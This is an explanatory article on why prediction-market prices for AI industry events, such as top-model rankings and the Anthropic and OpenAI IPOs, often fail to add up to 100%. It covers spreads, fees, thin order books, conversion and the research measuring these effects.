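# Why multi-outcome prediction markets give incoherent probabilities on AI industry events

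## What do the prices mean, and when are they incoherent?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A contract usually pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price lies between 0 and 100 cents. Journalists, traders and the exchanges read the price in cents as the event's percentage chance of happening. Two of the best-known exchanges, Polymarket, which settles trades on a blockchain, and Kalshi, which is federally regulated in the US, offer contracts on the AI industry. These cover events such as which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of a month, when OpenAI will go public, and what Anthropic will be worth when it goes public.

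In a multi-outcome prediction market, each possible answer usually trades as its own contract. Only trading can bring the separate prices into line, and it often fails to, so the prices don't add up to 100%, long shots cost too much, and the same answer has different prices on Polymarket and Kalshi. How much this matters to someone who wants a forecast depends on what a single price means and what rules a set of prices should obey.

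### A contract that pays one dollar

Each contract has YES shares, which pay $1 each if the stated answer proves right, and NO shares, which pay $1 each if it proves wrong. One of each is worth $1 whatever happens, and the exchanges create shares on that basis. On Polymarket, a trader can exchange a dollar of collateral (in a token called pUSD) for one YES and one NO share, which the company calls splitting. Merging turns the pair back into the dollar. At settlement, once the result is known, holders exchange winning shares for money. A stand-alone contract can occasionally settle with a fraction going to each side, but this never happens when Polymarket has linked several contracts as a contest with one winner.

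Most traders never split a dollar into a pair themselves, because ordinary trading also creates pairs. Suppose one person offers 60 cents for YES and another offers 40 cents for NO. The two offers add up to a dollar, so the exchange matches them, turns the dollar into a new pair and gives each buyer the side they bid on. Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* describes the same arithmetic, in which the two sides together pay $1.

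A YES price of 60 cents is read as a 60% probability because of how traders respond to it. A trader who gives YES a probability q expects the share to pay q dollars on average. At 60 cents, YES looks cheap to anyone whose q is above 0.6, and NO at 40 cents looks cheap to anyone whose q is below it. The first group's buying raises the YES price and the second group's lowers it, so the price where it settles reflects something about what the traders believe. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) states that, under standard assumptions, the YES price approximately equals the expected payout. Polymarket tells its users, without those qualifications, that "Prices Are Probabilities".

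Each contract also has more than one price. Its order book lists the waiting offers to buy and sell. The highest offer to buy is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, the gap between them is the spread, and their average is the midpoint. In Polymarket's example, the bid for YES is 34 cents and the ask is 40 cents. The site displays the midpoint, 37%, although a buyer pays 40 cents and a seller gets 34. If the spread is wider than 10 cents, the site instead shows the last traded price, which may be old.

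The maker is the trader whose offer waits in the order book, and the taker is the trader who accepts it. Depth is the number of contracts available at or near the quoted price. In one Kalshi example, the YES bid is 71 cents and the ask is 74 cents. A taker could sell 75,000 contracts at 71 cents but buy only 5,010 at 74 cents, so a fairly modest purchase would push the ask higher.

Every order on the YES side of the book is also an order on the NO side. Kalshi explains to programmers who use its data that a bid of 71 cents for YES is the same as an offer to sell NO at 29 cents, since the two prices add up to a dollar. YES and NO prices on a single contract therefore hardly ever contradict each other. Incoherence arises between contracts, whose orders are not linked in this way.

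### From one question to a group of contracts

Polymarket's *Markets & Events* defines an event as the question shown to users, which contains a group of yes-or-no contracts. (Polymarket calls each of these a "market"; "outcome contract" is less confusing.) For example, the event "Which company will have the best AI model at the end of December 2026?" contains the contract "Will Google have the best AI model at the end of December 2026?" and equivalent contracts for OpenAI and other companies. In July 2026, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December 2026?*, a third-party tracking page, showed Google at 12 cents, OpenAI at 9, xAI at 3 and DeepSeek at 2. It also showed contracts on "Company B" and "Company D", which are placeholders that Polymarket reserves for new contenders and advises traders to ignore until they are named.

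Each outcome contract has its own order book. If good news about Google arrives, traders buy the Google contract, but the price of the OpenAI contract stays the same until somebody trades that contract or changes an offer for it.

A second event, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, has the same structure but uses valuation ranges instead of company names. Seven of its eight outcome contracts cover ranges, and the eighth covers no stock-market listing by the end of 2027. In autumn 2026 the leading range was $1.50–1.75 trillion, where YES cost 68.3 cents and NO cost 37.3 cents. By the mirror rule the YES bid was 62.7 cents, so the midpoint was 65.5 cents. The page showed three probabilities for this range: 66% in the list of outcomes, 68% in the frequently asked questions (the ask, rounded) and 62.8% in a paragraph of commentary. A reader who quotes "the Polymarket probability"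 is choosing one of these figures, probably without knowing it.

### Three rules for three kinds of event

Prices are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. What those rules require depends on how the answers relate to one another.

In an event with one winner, the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1, so their YES prices should too. The total of those prices is called the price sum. This rule applies only if the listed answers are mutually exclusive (no two can both be right) and exhaustive (one of them must be right). Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues require both conditions in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* before they interpret the total. A list can easily be mutually exclusive without being exhaustive. Kalshi's *Collateral Return* gives the example of three named candidates for Secretary of State. At most one will get the job, but the Senate may confirm none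 of them, so the three prices may coherently add up to less than 1 and are incoherent only if they add up to more. In the Anthropic event, Polymarket's "no IPO" contract makes the list exhaustive by covering the case where the company doesn't go public.

When a market offers several deadlines for the same event, the outcomes overlap, so adding their prices is meaningless. If OpenAI lists its shares by September 30, it has also listed them by December 31, so the later deadline cannot be less likely than the earlier one. In June 2026 Dune, a blockchain-data company, reported 24% for September and 64% for December on Kalshi, and 15% and 53% on Polymarket. Both pairs of prices are consistent with this rule. The difference between the prices in each pair is the implied chance of a listing between the two dates, which was 40% on Kalshi and 38% on Polymarket.

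Prices that break the ladder rule let a trader lock in a profit. If September is at 30 cents and December is at 25, they can buy YES on December for 25 cents and NO on September for 70 cents, spending 95 cents in total. At least one of the two shares must pay $1, and both do if the listing falls between the dates.

A contract with a later date can coherently have a lower price. The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, an AI newsletter item from December 2025, reported that Polymarket gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model "by the end of March" and 65% for the end of June. These prices are coherent because the contracts concern which company leads on the closing date, and a company that leads in March can lose its lead by June. They would be incoherent if the contracts were deadlines, because anything that happened by the end of March would also have happened by the end of June.

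The third kind of event allows several right answers. Polymarket Guide's *Market Types* gives the example of whom Donald Trump would meet in 2025, where any number of names could prove correct. Suppose traders bet on which of three AI companies will release a new flagship model this quarter, and the contracts trade at 80, 70 and 40 cents. The prices add up to $1.90, which means the expected number of companies releasing a model is 1.9. No total from $0 to $3 is incoherent by itself, since anywhere from none to all three of the companies could release one.

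### Why a wrong total is free money

When exactly one answer can win, the prices should total 1 because any other total permits arbitrage, a combination of trades that makes a profit whatever happens. For example, suppose exactly one of companies A, B and C will win, each contract has a single price at which anyone can buy or sell, and there are no fees or wait for settlement. A complete set is one YES share on every answer, or one NO share on every answer.

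| Winner | YES on A, B, C | Complete YES set | NO on A, B, C | Complete NO set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1, $0, $0 | $1 | $0, $1, $1 | $2 |
| B | $0, $1, $0 | $1 | $1, $0, $1 | $2 |
| C | $0, $0, $1 | $1 | $1, $1, $0 | $2 |

Suppose first that the YES prices are 45, 30 and 15 cents, a price sum of 0.90. The complete YES set costs 90 cents and always pays $1, so buying it earns a certain profit of 10 cents.

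Now suppose the YES prices are 50, 35 and 25 cents, which sum to $1.10. The NO shares cost 50, 65 and 75 cents, so the complete NO set costs $1.90. It always pays $2, because two of the three companies must lose, so the profit is again 10 cents. In general, if the YES prices sum to S dollars, the YES set earns 1 − S, and the NO set costs 3 − S and pays 2, so it earns S − 1. One of the two sets therefore makes a profit unless S is exactly 1.

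The argument holds for any number of answers. With n answers, the complete NO set costs n − S and pays n − 1, so the profit is still S − 1. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) extends the argument to partial sets. With three answers, NO on A plus NO on B pays the same as $1 in cash plus YES on C, whichever answer wins. Polymarket lets traders make this exchange, called conversion, before the event is over.

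Real order books have a spread, so it matters which prices are summed. A trader who buys YES on every outcome pays the asks, so that trade makes a profit only if the asks total less than 1. Buying NO on every outcome makes a profit only if the YES bids total more than 1, since each NO share costs a dollar minus the YES bid. Midpoints that total 1.03 violate the rule that probabilities sum to 1, but traders may not be able to profit from them.

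### Coherent prices can still be wrong

Arbitrage pushes the sum of the prices toward 1, but it doesn't make each price accurate. Prices are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that contracts at 20 cents pay out about 20% of the time. Suppose that 100 events each have three companies priced at 70, 20 and 10 cents, and that the favorite wins 82 times, the second company 14 times and the outsider 4 times. The prices are coherent because they sum to 1 for every event, but they are badly calibrated because the 70-cent contracts pay out 82% of the time and the 10-cent contracts 4%. This error, with outsiders overpriced and favorites underpriced, is common in betting and is called the favorite-longshot bias.

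A trader who spotted the pattern could buy every favorite at 70 cents and earn an average of 12 cents a share. But the trader would lose the whole 70 cents in 18 events out of 100, and would profit on average only if the pattern continued. Trading complete sets carries no such risk, which is one reason to expect traders to correct prices that add up to the wrong total sooner than prices that misstate the odds.

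Calibration and coherence are related because exactly one contract wins in a one-winner event, so calibrated prices must add up to 1 on average over many events. If the totals come to 1.05 month after month, the prices are too high on average, and we can tell this without checking which answers won. An outsider can test coherence today by adding up the prices, while testing calibration takes a long record of settled contracts.

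### Whose probability is it?

Even a coherent price might not match anyone's opinion of the probability. Researchers who ran the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange for election contracts that opened in 1988, had interpreted its prices as "market probabilities", and the economist Charles Manski objected that nobody had shown why. His paper *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004) assumes traders with differing beliefs and limited budgets, who each stake their entire budget on whichever side looks cheap. At a price of 75 cents, the YES buyer puts up three quarters of every dollar and the NO buyer one quarter. So three quarters of the money is on YES, and if budgets are unrelated to beliefs, three quarters of the traders think the chance is above 75%. The price does not show how far above 75% their estimates are, or how far below it the other traders' estimates are.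 For a price p, the average belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p², which at 75 cents means from 56% to about 94%.

That range is so wide because of the assumption that people bet everything they have on the slightest disagreement with the price. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) let traders choose how much to stake. People who dislike risk bet little when the price is near their own estimate and more when it is far off. Under logarithmic utility, a standard description of such people, the number of shares each one buys is proportional to the gap between their belief and the price. Purchases and sales then balance when the price equals the average belief, again provided that wealth and belief are unrelated. If they are related, the average gives richer traders more weight. With other attitudes to risk and beliefs spread over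 a 10-point range, the price was typically within one percentage point of the average belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's model a "worst-case scenario". *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, a parallel reply by Steven Gjerstad, also traces the problem to the model's lack of risk aversion.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also had some evidence for their theory. In a free American football contest, an average of 1,320 players per game stated their probabilities for each result, and real-money market prices for the same games were close to the players' average. The players were football fans outside the market, not traders in AI contracts, but the result is hard to reconcile with gaps as large as Manski's model permits.

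*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that nobody had claimed prices measure traders' average belief, only that they predict well. Predictive accuracy seems the right test for someone reading AI odds. If contracts priced at 24 cents pay out about 24% of the time, that reader doesn't need to know what the average trader thinks about an OpenAI listing. But track records have to show this accuracy before the reader can treat a price as a probability.

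Wolfers and Zitzewitz qualify their result by warning that prices close to $0 or $1 may be poorer guides, especially where beliefs differ widely or something limits trading. Events with many possible outcomes produce a lot of such prices. In the Anthropic valuation event, four of the eight contracts had midpoints below 2 cents.

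## When is a total other than 100% a real incoherence?

The percentages in a market on an AI event can add up to 114%, 185% or 250%, but few such totals are incoherences that traders could exploit. The total may be a sum of ask prices, or of prices the website displayed from an almost empty order book. Sometimes several answers can be right at once, and sometimes the list leaves out a possible winner, in which case the total should be below 100%.

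### Adding up the Anthropic valuation event

The Anthropic event has one winner and a complete list of answers, so its probabilities must total 100%. The table lists the asks Polymarket displayed in early November 2026, the bids (a dollar minus each NO price), and the midpoints.

| Valuation at listing | Bid (cents) | Midpoint | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1.25 trillion | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 5.1 | 6.45 | 7.8 |
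| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 62.7 | 65.5 | 68.3 |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 15.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 3.2 | 7.15 | 11.1 |
| $2.25–2.50 trillion | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| $2.50 trillion or more | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| No listing by end of 2027 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **87.8** | **100.9** | **114.0** |

At these quotes, the complete YES set costs $1.14 and pays $1, a loss of 14.0 cents before fees. The complete NO set costs about $7.12 and pays $7, a loss of 12.2 cents.

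These quotes are also compatible with the rules of probability. Setting each answer's probability equal to its bid gives a total of 87.8%. The asks total 114 cents, so the probabilities can rise to a total of 100% without any of them exceeding its ask. In general, when exactly one of the listed answers must win, some coherent set of probabilities fits between the bids and asks as long as the bids total at most $1 and the asks total at least $1.

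The midpoint total of 100.9 cents is close to 100, but that is weak evidence that each midpoint is right. For the $2.00–2.25 trillion range, the bid implies a chance of about 3% and the ask about 11%, while the site displays 7%. That range and the two just below it account for 19.5 of the 26.2 cents between the bid total and the ask total, so most of the uncertainty is in the ranges readers care about.

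A reader of the same page who used the ask price for every range, as its FAQ does for the top two, would get a total of 114%. A reader might also leave out the last row because it isn't a valuation. Here that would only lower the midpoint total from 100.9 to 99.3 cents, because traders thought a listing by the end of 2027 was nearly certain. If they had doubted it, the seven valuation ranges alone would have totaled much less than 100%.

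### Displayed prices from an almost empty book

Polymarket's *Which company has the #2 AI model end of June?* listed 15 companies. Only the owner of the second-ranked model on a public leaderboard could win. In mid-May 2026, the site showed Anthropic at 76%, Google at 16%, and the Chinese companies Meituan, Z.ai and Moonshot at 13 or 14% each. The displayed prices for all 15 companies added up to about 185%.

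Those figures can't be a coherent set of probabilities, but people may not have been able to trade at them. In the month or so since the event opened, traders had exchanged only $2,690 across all 15 contracts, and no more than $328 on any one of them.

Under the display rule in Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook*, each figure was either the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask or, if the spread was wider than 10 cents, the last traded price. Either can mislead when there are few offers, and for long shots the error in the midpoint tends to be upward. Suppose a company has practically no chance of winning, nobody bids more than a fraction of a cent, and the lowest ask is 10 cents. The site then shows 5%. Because a bid can't fall below zero, a wide spread on a hopeless contract can only raise its midpoint. Fourteen such contracts would add 70 points to the total. A wide spread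 lowers the midpoint for a strong favorite, because the ask can't go above a dollar, but an event has only one favorite to offset the many long shots.

The last traded price, by contrast, can be out of date, because it stays on display until somebody trades again. Suppose a company's contract trades at 40 cents in early May. A rival then releases a better model, and the rival's contract trades at 75 cents. If the first contract has a wide spread and nobody trades it again, the two displayed prices total 115%, even though no trader may ever have held both opinions at once.

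The display rule allows a rough test of the 185% total. If every figure were a midpoint, each bid would be at most 5 cents below its figure. Subtracting 5 cents from each figure, with a floor of zero, and allowing for rounding gives bids that total at least 120 cents. Anyone could then have bought the complete NO set for a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents, before fees. Such an offer may have existed for a few shares, but it seems likelier that several of the figures were old trades in contracts with wide spreads. Only the order books could settle it.

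Sites that republish the prices may apply a different rule. In late April 2026, Orrery's *Will Meta have the #2 AI model at the end of May* listed Meta at 27 cents, with a 44-cent spread and no trades in the previous 24 hours. The listed price had still risen 3.5 points in those 24 hours, so Orrery must have calculated it from unfilled orders. If 27 cents was the midpoint, the bid was 5 cents and the ask was 49. Under its own rule, Polymarket would have displayed the price of the last trade, however old it was.

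A contract that has never traded can still look like an even bet. Orrery's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* showed "Company G" and "any other company" at 50 cents each, although neither had traded. The figure is presumably the midpoint between the lowest and highest possible prices. These two contracts would add a dollar to the total without containing any information.

The event on first place, which had the same leaderboard and closing date as the #2 event, had a total much closer to 100%. This event, Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June?*, had $1.45 million of trading, and the prices of the first eight companies on its list added up to about 101%. A total can also be close to 100% when there has been little trading. In June 2026, soon after it opened, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* had only $11,618 of trading across 15 contracts.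 Anthropic was at 67%, Google at 15%, OpenAI at 11% and xAI at 2.5%, with the other eleven companies at about 1% or less, so the total was only a little over 100%. Midpoints depend on the offers currently waiting rather than on past trades, so an event with little trading can still display sensible prices if somebody keeps offers with narrow spreads in every book.

### When several companies can be right

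In mid-May 2026, the 14 prices in Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* added up to about 250%. Google was at 77%, OpenAI at 41% and xAI at 21%, and eleven other companies were between 7% and 15%. Anthropic was not on the list. Each contract pays if its company reaches first place by the deadline, even in a tie. Several companies could do that in turn, so a total above 100% is coherent. This total implies that, on average, about 2.5 of the listed companies would reach first place.

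There is still reason to doubt the total of 2.5. The eleven cheapest contracts contribute 1.11 of it, which implies that, on average, more than one company from a group including ByteDance, Meta and Mistral would reach first place before the end of the year. Alibaba was at 9% although nobody had ever traded its contract, and Z.ai was at 11% on $82 of trading. These prices look inflated, like those of the long shots in the #2 event, but the total can't show that here because more than one company can win.

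This event can be tested against the one for which company is first at the end of 2026. A company that is first at noon on December 31 must also have been first by the end of that day. Its price in the "by" event should therefore be at least as high as its price in the "on" event, or traders could lock in a profit, as they could with an inconsistent pair of deadlines. Google had 77% in the "by" event and 15% in the "on" event, OpenAI had 41% and 11%, and xAI had 21% and 2.5%. The other eleven companies also pass, with at least 7% each in the "by" event and about 1% or less in the "on" event. A strict test would need prices from the same moment, and these are a few weeks apart, but the gaps are wide enough that this probably doesn't matter.

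This comparison works only if the two events' rules are compatible. Both use the same leaderboard with the same setting, and the "by" event has the looser tie rule, so any company that wins the "on" contract should also win the "by" contract. If the "on" event had the looser rule, a company could tie for first on the day and win only the "on" contract, so a higher "on" price might be reasonable. The test also detects only "by" prices that are too low, but in a thinly traded event they are more likely to be too high.

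Readers can also make the opposite mistake and see a conflict between events that can both happen. Polymarket gave Anthropic a 76% chance of owning the second-ranked model at the end of June and, in a separate event, a 67% chance of owning the top one. These add up to 143% without being incoherent, because the leaderboard ranks models and one company can own both.

### When the winner isn't on the list

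Kalshi has an event on which company's model will have the highest coding score on LiveBench, an AI benchmark site. The contract terms, *CODINGMODEL*, specify a single check of the ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern time on the closing date. If several companies tie for first, the $1 payout is split equally among their contracts, with each share rounded down to a whole cent. A three-way tie would pay 33 cents on each of the three contracts, or 99 cents in all, so ties hardly affect what the prices should total.

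An outcome with no contract can affect the total much more. Sun Media's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), an August report from a Taiwanese news service, explains that all nine contracts pay nothing if a company without a contract comes first. If the chance of that is u, a set of all nine YES contracts is worth 1 − u dollars on average, so fair prices should total 1 − u.

The missing answer also changes which totals allow arbitrage. If the nine prices total 90 cents, buying YES on all of them is no longer safe, because the set pays nothing if an outsider wins. But if the YES bids total more than $1, buying NO on all nine companies still guarantees a profit before fees. The set costs less than $8, and it pays $8 if a listed company wins and $9 if an outsider does.

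Earlier prices on this question left little or no probability for companies other than the three shown. In June 2026, Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* showed Anthropic at 62%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 6%, leaving 1% for all other companies combined. In December 2025, Robinhood's page of the same name showed three prices for the previous edition of the question, 73, 30 and 6 cents, which total 109 cents. Robinhood is a brokerage app where customers can buy at the prices shown, so these are probably asks, which may total more than $1. If they were bids, they would be incoherent even if the list omitted some companies.

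By August there was good reason to think an unlisted company might win. Sun Media reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points and that a model from Abacus.AI, which had no contract on Kalshi, was fifth with 82.47. Abacus.AI had made it by fine-tuning Kimi K3, a Moonshot model that ranked ninth. An eight-member panel gave a median probability of 9.5% that an unlisted company would win. On that estimate, the fair prices of the nine listed contracts would total 90.5 cents.

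The panel also disagreed with Kalshi's traders about the favorite. Its median was 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI, while Kalshi's bid for Anthropic was near 60 cents. The missing answer explains very little of that difference. Even if an outsider were certain not to win, the panel's 35.0% would rise only to 38.7% (35.0 divided by 0.905), still more than 20 points below the bid. Seven of the eight members thought the factor most likely to change the contest was the lack of a Codex-branded coding model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series. The panel and the traders had different forecasts, which can happen even when both sets of probabilities are coherent.

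It is unclear how much weight the panel deserves, because its members are anonymous and may not be people. Sun Media describes its "AI jury" as eight experts from different fields who assess AI questions, but the name would also suit a panel of eight language models. The 36.7% median is weak evidence that they are models. The median of eight whole-number percentages always ends in .0 or .5, so at least one member answered in fractions of a percent or somebody rescaled the results. I would expect that more often from software than from people.

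A group's median forecasts can be incoherent too, even if each member's probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose three forecasters consider three companies. Each rules out a different company and gives the other two 50% each. The median for every company is then 50%, and the medians total 150%.

### A check for any event

1. Read the rules and decide whether two answers can both be right. The words "which companies" and "by" are warning signs. Orrery labels Polymarket's one-winner events "neg-risk", and Polymarket includes a field of that name in its order-book data. If several answers can win, ignore the total and look for one answer that implies another, as being first on a date implies being first by that date.
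2. Look for an answer that covers everything else, such as "no IPO" or "any other company". If there isn't one, fair prices can total less than $1.
3. Take the YES and NO buying prices for every contract from the exchange itself, at the same moment, and turn them into bids and asks as in the table above. Where there is no offer, count the bid as zero and the ask as $1. This stops an empty contract from passing for an even bet.
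4. Add the bids. In an event with at most one winner, a total above $1 is a real incoherence, whether or not the list is complete.
5. Add the asks. A total below $1 is a real incoherence only if one of the listed answers must win.
6. If neither total breaks its limit, coherent probabilities fit inside the quotes, however odd the displayed percentages look. If one does, check the depth and the fees before calling it free money.

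## Why does arbitrage not make the prices add up?

A wrong total would be free money if each answer had a single price, there were no fees and bets settled immediately. On a real exchange, a trader has to buy each answer in a complete set from a separate order book, and doing so often costs more than the error is worth. Polymarket also makes it much easier to profit from a total above $1 than from one below it, and most of the remaining errors are totals below $1.

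### How separate order books drift apart

Suppose ten companies' contracts have midpoints that total $1, and a strong new model raises Google's midpoint from 12 to 20 cents. The midpoints then total $1.08 until trades or new offers lower the other nine by a combined 8 cents.

Market makers have a reason to act quickly, because an old bid for OpenAI is now too high and better-informed traders will sell to them at that price. Arbitrageurs don't need an opinion about any company, but they can't profit from a midpoint total of $1.08 if the bids they would sell at total only 97 cents.

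*Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) measured this drift in 9,988 one-winner Polymarket events with 2 to 10 answers. The researchers had trade data rather than live order books, so they used the price of each contract's latest purchase as its ask and the price of its latest sale as its bid. The midpoints of an event's contracts added up to about $1 on average over the event's whole life, regardless of the number of answers.

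That average hides how the midpoint total varies with the number of answers, because events with few answers usually had a price for every answer only near settlement, when all prices are tight. When Zang and colleagues compared events equally far from settlement, the total rose with the number of answers, most steeply between 7 and 30 days before settlement. They estimate that a ten-answer event has a midpoint total about 10 cents higher than a three-answer event at that stage, and about 1 cent higher on the final day.

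### What a complete set costs

A buyer of a complete YES set pays the ask on every answer, so the spreads add up. Zang and colleagues found that the cost above $1 grows by about 4 cents each time the number of answers doubles, and 96% of that growth comes from the gaps between asks and midpoints. To check this explanation, they bundled unrelated yes-or-no contracts and priced each bundle as if it were one event. The bundles reproduced about half of the growth.

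The other half probably reflects the low prices of most answers in a large event. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) examined 600 Polymarket contracts in early 2026. The median spread was about 18% of the midpoint for contracts below 10 cents and 4% for contracts between 40 and 60 cents. The cheap contract still has the smaller spread in cents, at roughly 0.9 cents on a 5-cent contract against 2 cents on a 50-cent one. But the prices in a fifteen-answer event add up to about a dollar, so most of them are low, and someone buying every answer pays a spread on each.

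The no-arbitrage condition in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* accounts for these costs by adding δ to the price of every contract. Buying a YES set makes no profit as long as the prices, plus δ for each contract, total at least $1. With fifteen answers and a δ of 1 cent, the prices can total as little as 85 cents without making the YES set profitable. The same reasoning for NO shares gives an upper limit of $1.15.

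Minimum price steps add to the cost. If an exchange accepts only whole cents, nobody can offer YES for less than 1 cent, so fourteen companies with almost no chance of winning add at least 14 cents to the ask total. With steps of a tenth of a cent, they might add only 1.4 cents. Polymarket has used both sizes. Zang and colleagues calculate that the steps could account for anywhere from 4% to 44% of the growth in spread costs, depending on which size applied.

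Fees also reduce the profit from arbitrage. On tech and finance contracts, Polymarket charges the taker 0.05 × p × (1 − p) dollars per share, where p is the share's price. The fee is 1.25 cents on a 50-cent share and 0.45 cents on a 10-cent share. The multiplier was 0.04 until November 20, 2026. For a complete set, the fee depends on how evenly the probability is spread over the answers. It is close to zero if one answer is nearly certain and approaches 5 cents if there are many equally likely answers. At the midpoints of the Anthropic valuation event, the fee would be about 2.7 cents, so a YES set would have to cost less than about 97 cents to yield a profit.

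Makers pay no fee, so a trader can avoid both the fee and the spread by posting bids on every answer and waiting for sellers. But the sellers then decide which bids to fill and when.

### A 5-cent gap that disappears

In this invented event, the best asks for companies A, B and C are 45, 30 and 20 cents. They total 95 cents, so buying one share of each appears to guarantee a profit of 5 cents. Sellers are offering at least 500 shares each of A and B at those prices, but only 20 shares of C at 20 cents, with 80 more at 24 cents and 400 more at 29 cents.

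| Sets bought | A | B | C | Cost of a set | Fees | Profit per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 45 | 30 | 20 | 95 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Next 80 | 45 | 30 | 24 | 99 | 3.2 | −2.2 |
| Next 400 | 45 | 30 | 29 | 104 | 3.3 | −7.3 |

Without fees, a trader could earn at most $1.80, by buying 100 sets. With fees, only the first 20 sets are worth buying, for a total profit of 38 cents. The hundreds of shares of A and B on offer don't increase the profit, because each set must also include a share of C.

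Dubach found that in real order books the best price level typically holds only about 14% of the shares available at the ten best levels, so a large order soon reaches worse prices. Contracts with more trading and a longer history had more depth, as did contracts priced near $0 or $1, so a long shot doesn't always have the fewest shares on offer. Zang and colleagues have indirect evidence that the costs are concentrated where trades are small. When they looked only at moments when the latest trade in every contract was for at least 100 shares, the cost of a set no longer rose measurably with the number of answers.

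The trade in the table also has to go through in three order books. A trader can send Polymarket a fill-or-kill order, which buys the full quantity immediately or not at all, but each order covers only one contract. According to *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), a benchmark for running prediction-market strategies, Polymarket's order types don't guarantee that all parts of a multi-contract trade fill together. Suppose the trader buys A and B for 75 cents, but someone else has just bought the 20-cent shares of C. The trader can then complete the set at a loss, or keep a bet that loses the whole 75 cents if C wins.

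### Turning NO shares back into cash

Buying the NO side has the same costs, but conversion removes the wait for settlement. It relies on NO on A plus NO on B being worth $1 plus YES on C, whichever of the three wins. To derive this, let Y<sub>A</sub> be the payout of a YES share on A, so that a NO share on A pays N<sub>A</sub> = 1 − Y<sub>A</sub>. A trader who holds NO on A and NO on B therefore receives

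N<sub>A</sub> + N<sub>B</sub> = (1 − Y<sub>A</sub>) + (1 − Y<sub>B</sub>) = 2 − (Y<sub>A</sub> + Y<sub>B</sub>).

Exactly one of A, B and C wins, so Y<sub>A</sub> + Y<sub>B</sub> = 1 − Y<sub>C</sub>. Substituting this gives

N<sub>A</sub> + N<sub>B</sub> = 1 + Y<sub>C</sub>.

With more answers, one NO share on each of any k answers is worth k − 1 dollars plus one YES share on each of the others. When k = 1, the cash term is zero, so a single NO share is worth the same as one YES share on every other answer. Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets* uses this case to introduce conversion.

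ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* describes the program that carries out the exchange. The $1 in cash comes from the $2 of collateral that backs the A and B shares, $1 for each pair of YES and NO. After the program withdraws the two NO shares and issues a YES share on C, one YES share on each company remains. Only one of those can pay, so $1 covers all three and the program can release the other $1.

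Suppose the YES bids on outcomes A, B and C are 50, 35 and 22 cents, a total of $1.07. NO on A costs 50 cents and NO on B costs 65. The trader buys both for $1.15, converts them into $1 plus a YES share on C, and sells that share for 22 cents. The profit before fees is 7 cents, the amount by which the bids exceed $1. Buying and converting all three NO shares would earn the same. Either way, the trader has the money back within minutes and can repeat the trade elsewhere.

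Polymarket offers conversion in this direction only. A trader can't exchange $1 and a YES share on C for NO shares on A and B. If the YES asks are 45, 30 and 18 cents, a complete YES set costs 93 cents and will pay $1 at settlement, but the trader can't redeem it for $1 before then. Settlement can be months away for an AI event, and tying up money for that long has a cost.

### Nearly all the remaining errors are cheap YES sets

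If the ability to convert affects prices, totals above $1 should be rarer than totals below $1. Gebele and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with three datasets.

| Data | Coverage | Used to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trades from Polymarket's early years, when pools of shares set prices by formula | 51 one-winner events, 235 contracts, about 53,000 trades | Violations, durations and profits |
| Trades since order books replaced the pools | 32,702 events listed by the end of 2025, 259 million trades | Profits |
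| Full order books | Sampled hours from April 14 to May 19, 2026 | Violations and durations |

For the order-book sample, they rebuilt the list of waiting offers after every update and calculated what each combination of shares would cost at the available depth, after taker fees. They counted each unbroken period when some combination would have made a profit as one episode. They found 2,098 episodes on the YES side, where Polymarket offers no conversion, and 36 on the NO side, where it does.

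YES bids rarely total enough above $1 to cover the cost of the trade. Nearly all the violations are complete YES sets, or equivalent combinations, that cost less than $1. This is consistent with the midpoint totals above $1 that Zang and colleagues found, because the bids in those events may still have totaled less than $1.

When Polymarket used pools and had no conversion, the two sides had broadly similar numbers of violations. That fits the explanation, though Gebele and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as a before-and-after experiment, since trading volume, liquidity and the way prices were set also changed. The order-book count may also include false violations. If any of the sampled lists left out a possible winner, a cheap YES set on that list wasn't a violation. Such lists would inflate the YES count but not the NO count, although they would have to be very common to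 produce a ratio of 58 to 1.

The evidence on duration is weaker. The episodes on the two sides add up to 2,134, but the duration analysis covers only 624, and Gebele and colleagues don't explain the difference. The analysis may have left out some episodes that began before a sampled hour or continued after it. The two totals may also come from different versions of a sample that the researchers were still extending. The main finding doesn't depend on the explanation, because the episodes with exact durations are just as lopsided, with 253 on the YES side and 5 on the NO side.

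Those 258 timed episodes were short, with a median of 16.15 seconds on the YES side and 7.99 seconds on the NO side. Five episodes are too few to show that conversion speeds up the correction. The 16-second figure also leaves out the other 366 of the 624 episodes, which lasted from the start of the sampled hour to its end. Gebele and colleagues could say only that each of these had lasted at least 50 minutes. They make up 59% of the 624, so the median for the whole group must be at least 50 minutes, even though anyone willing to hold the shares could have profited from the errors.

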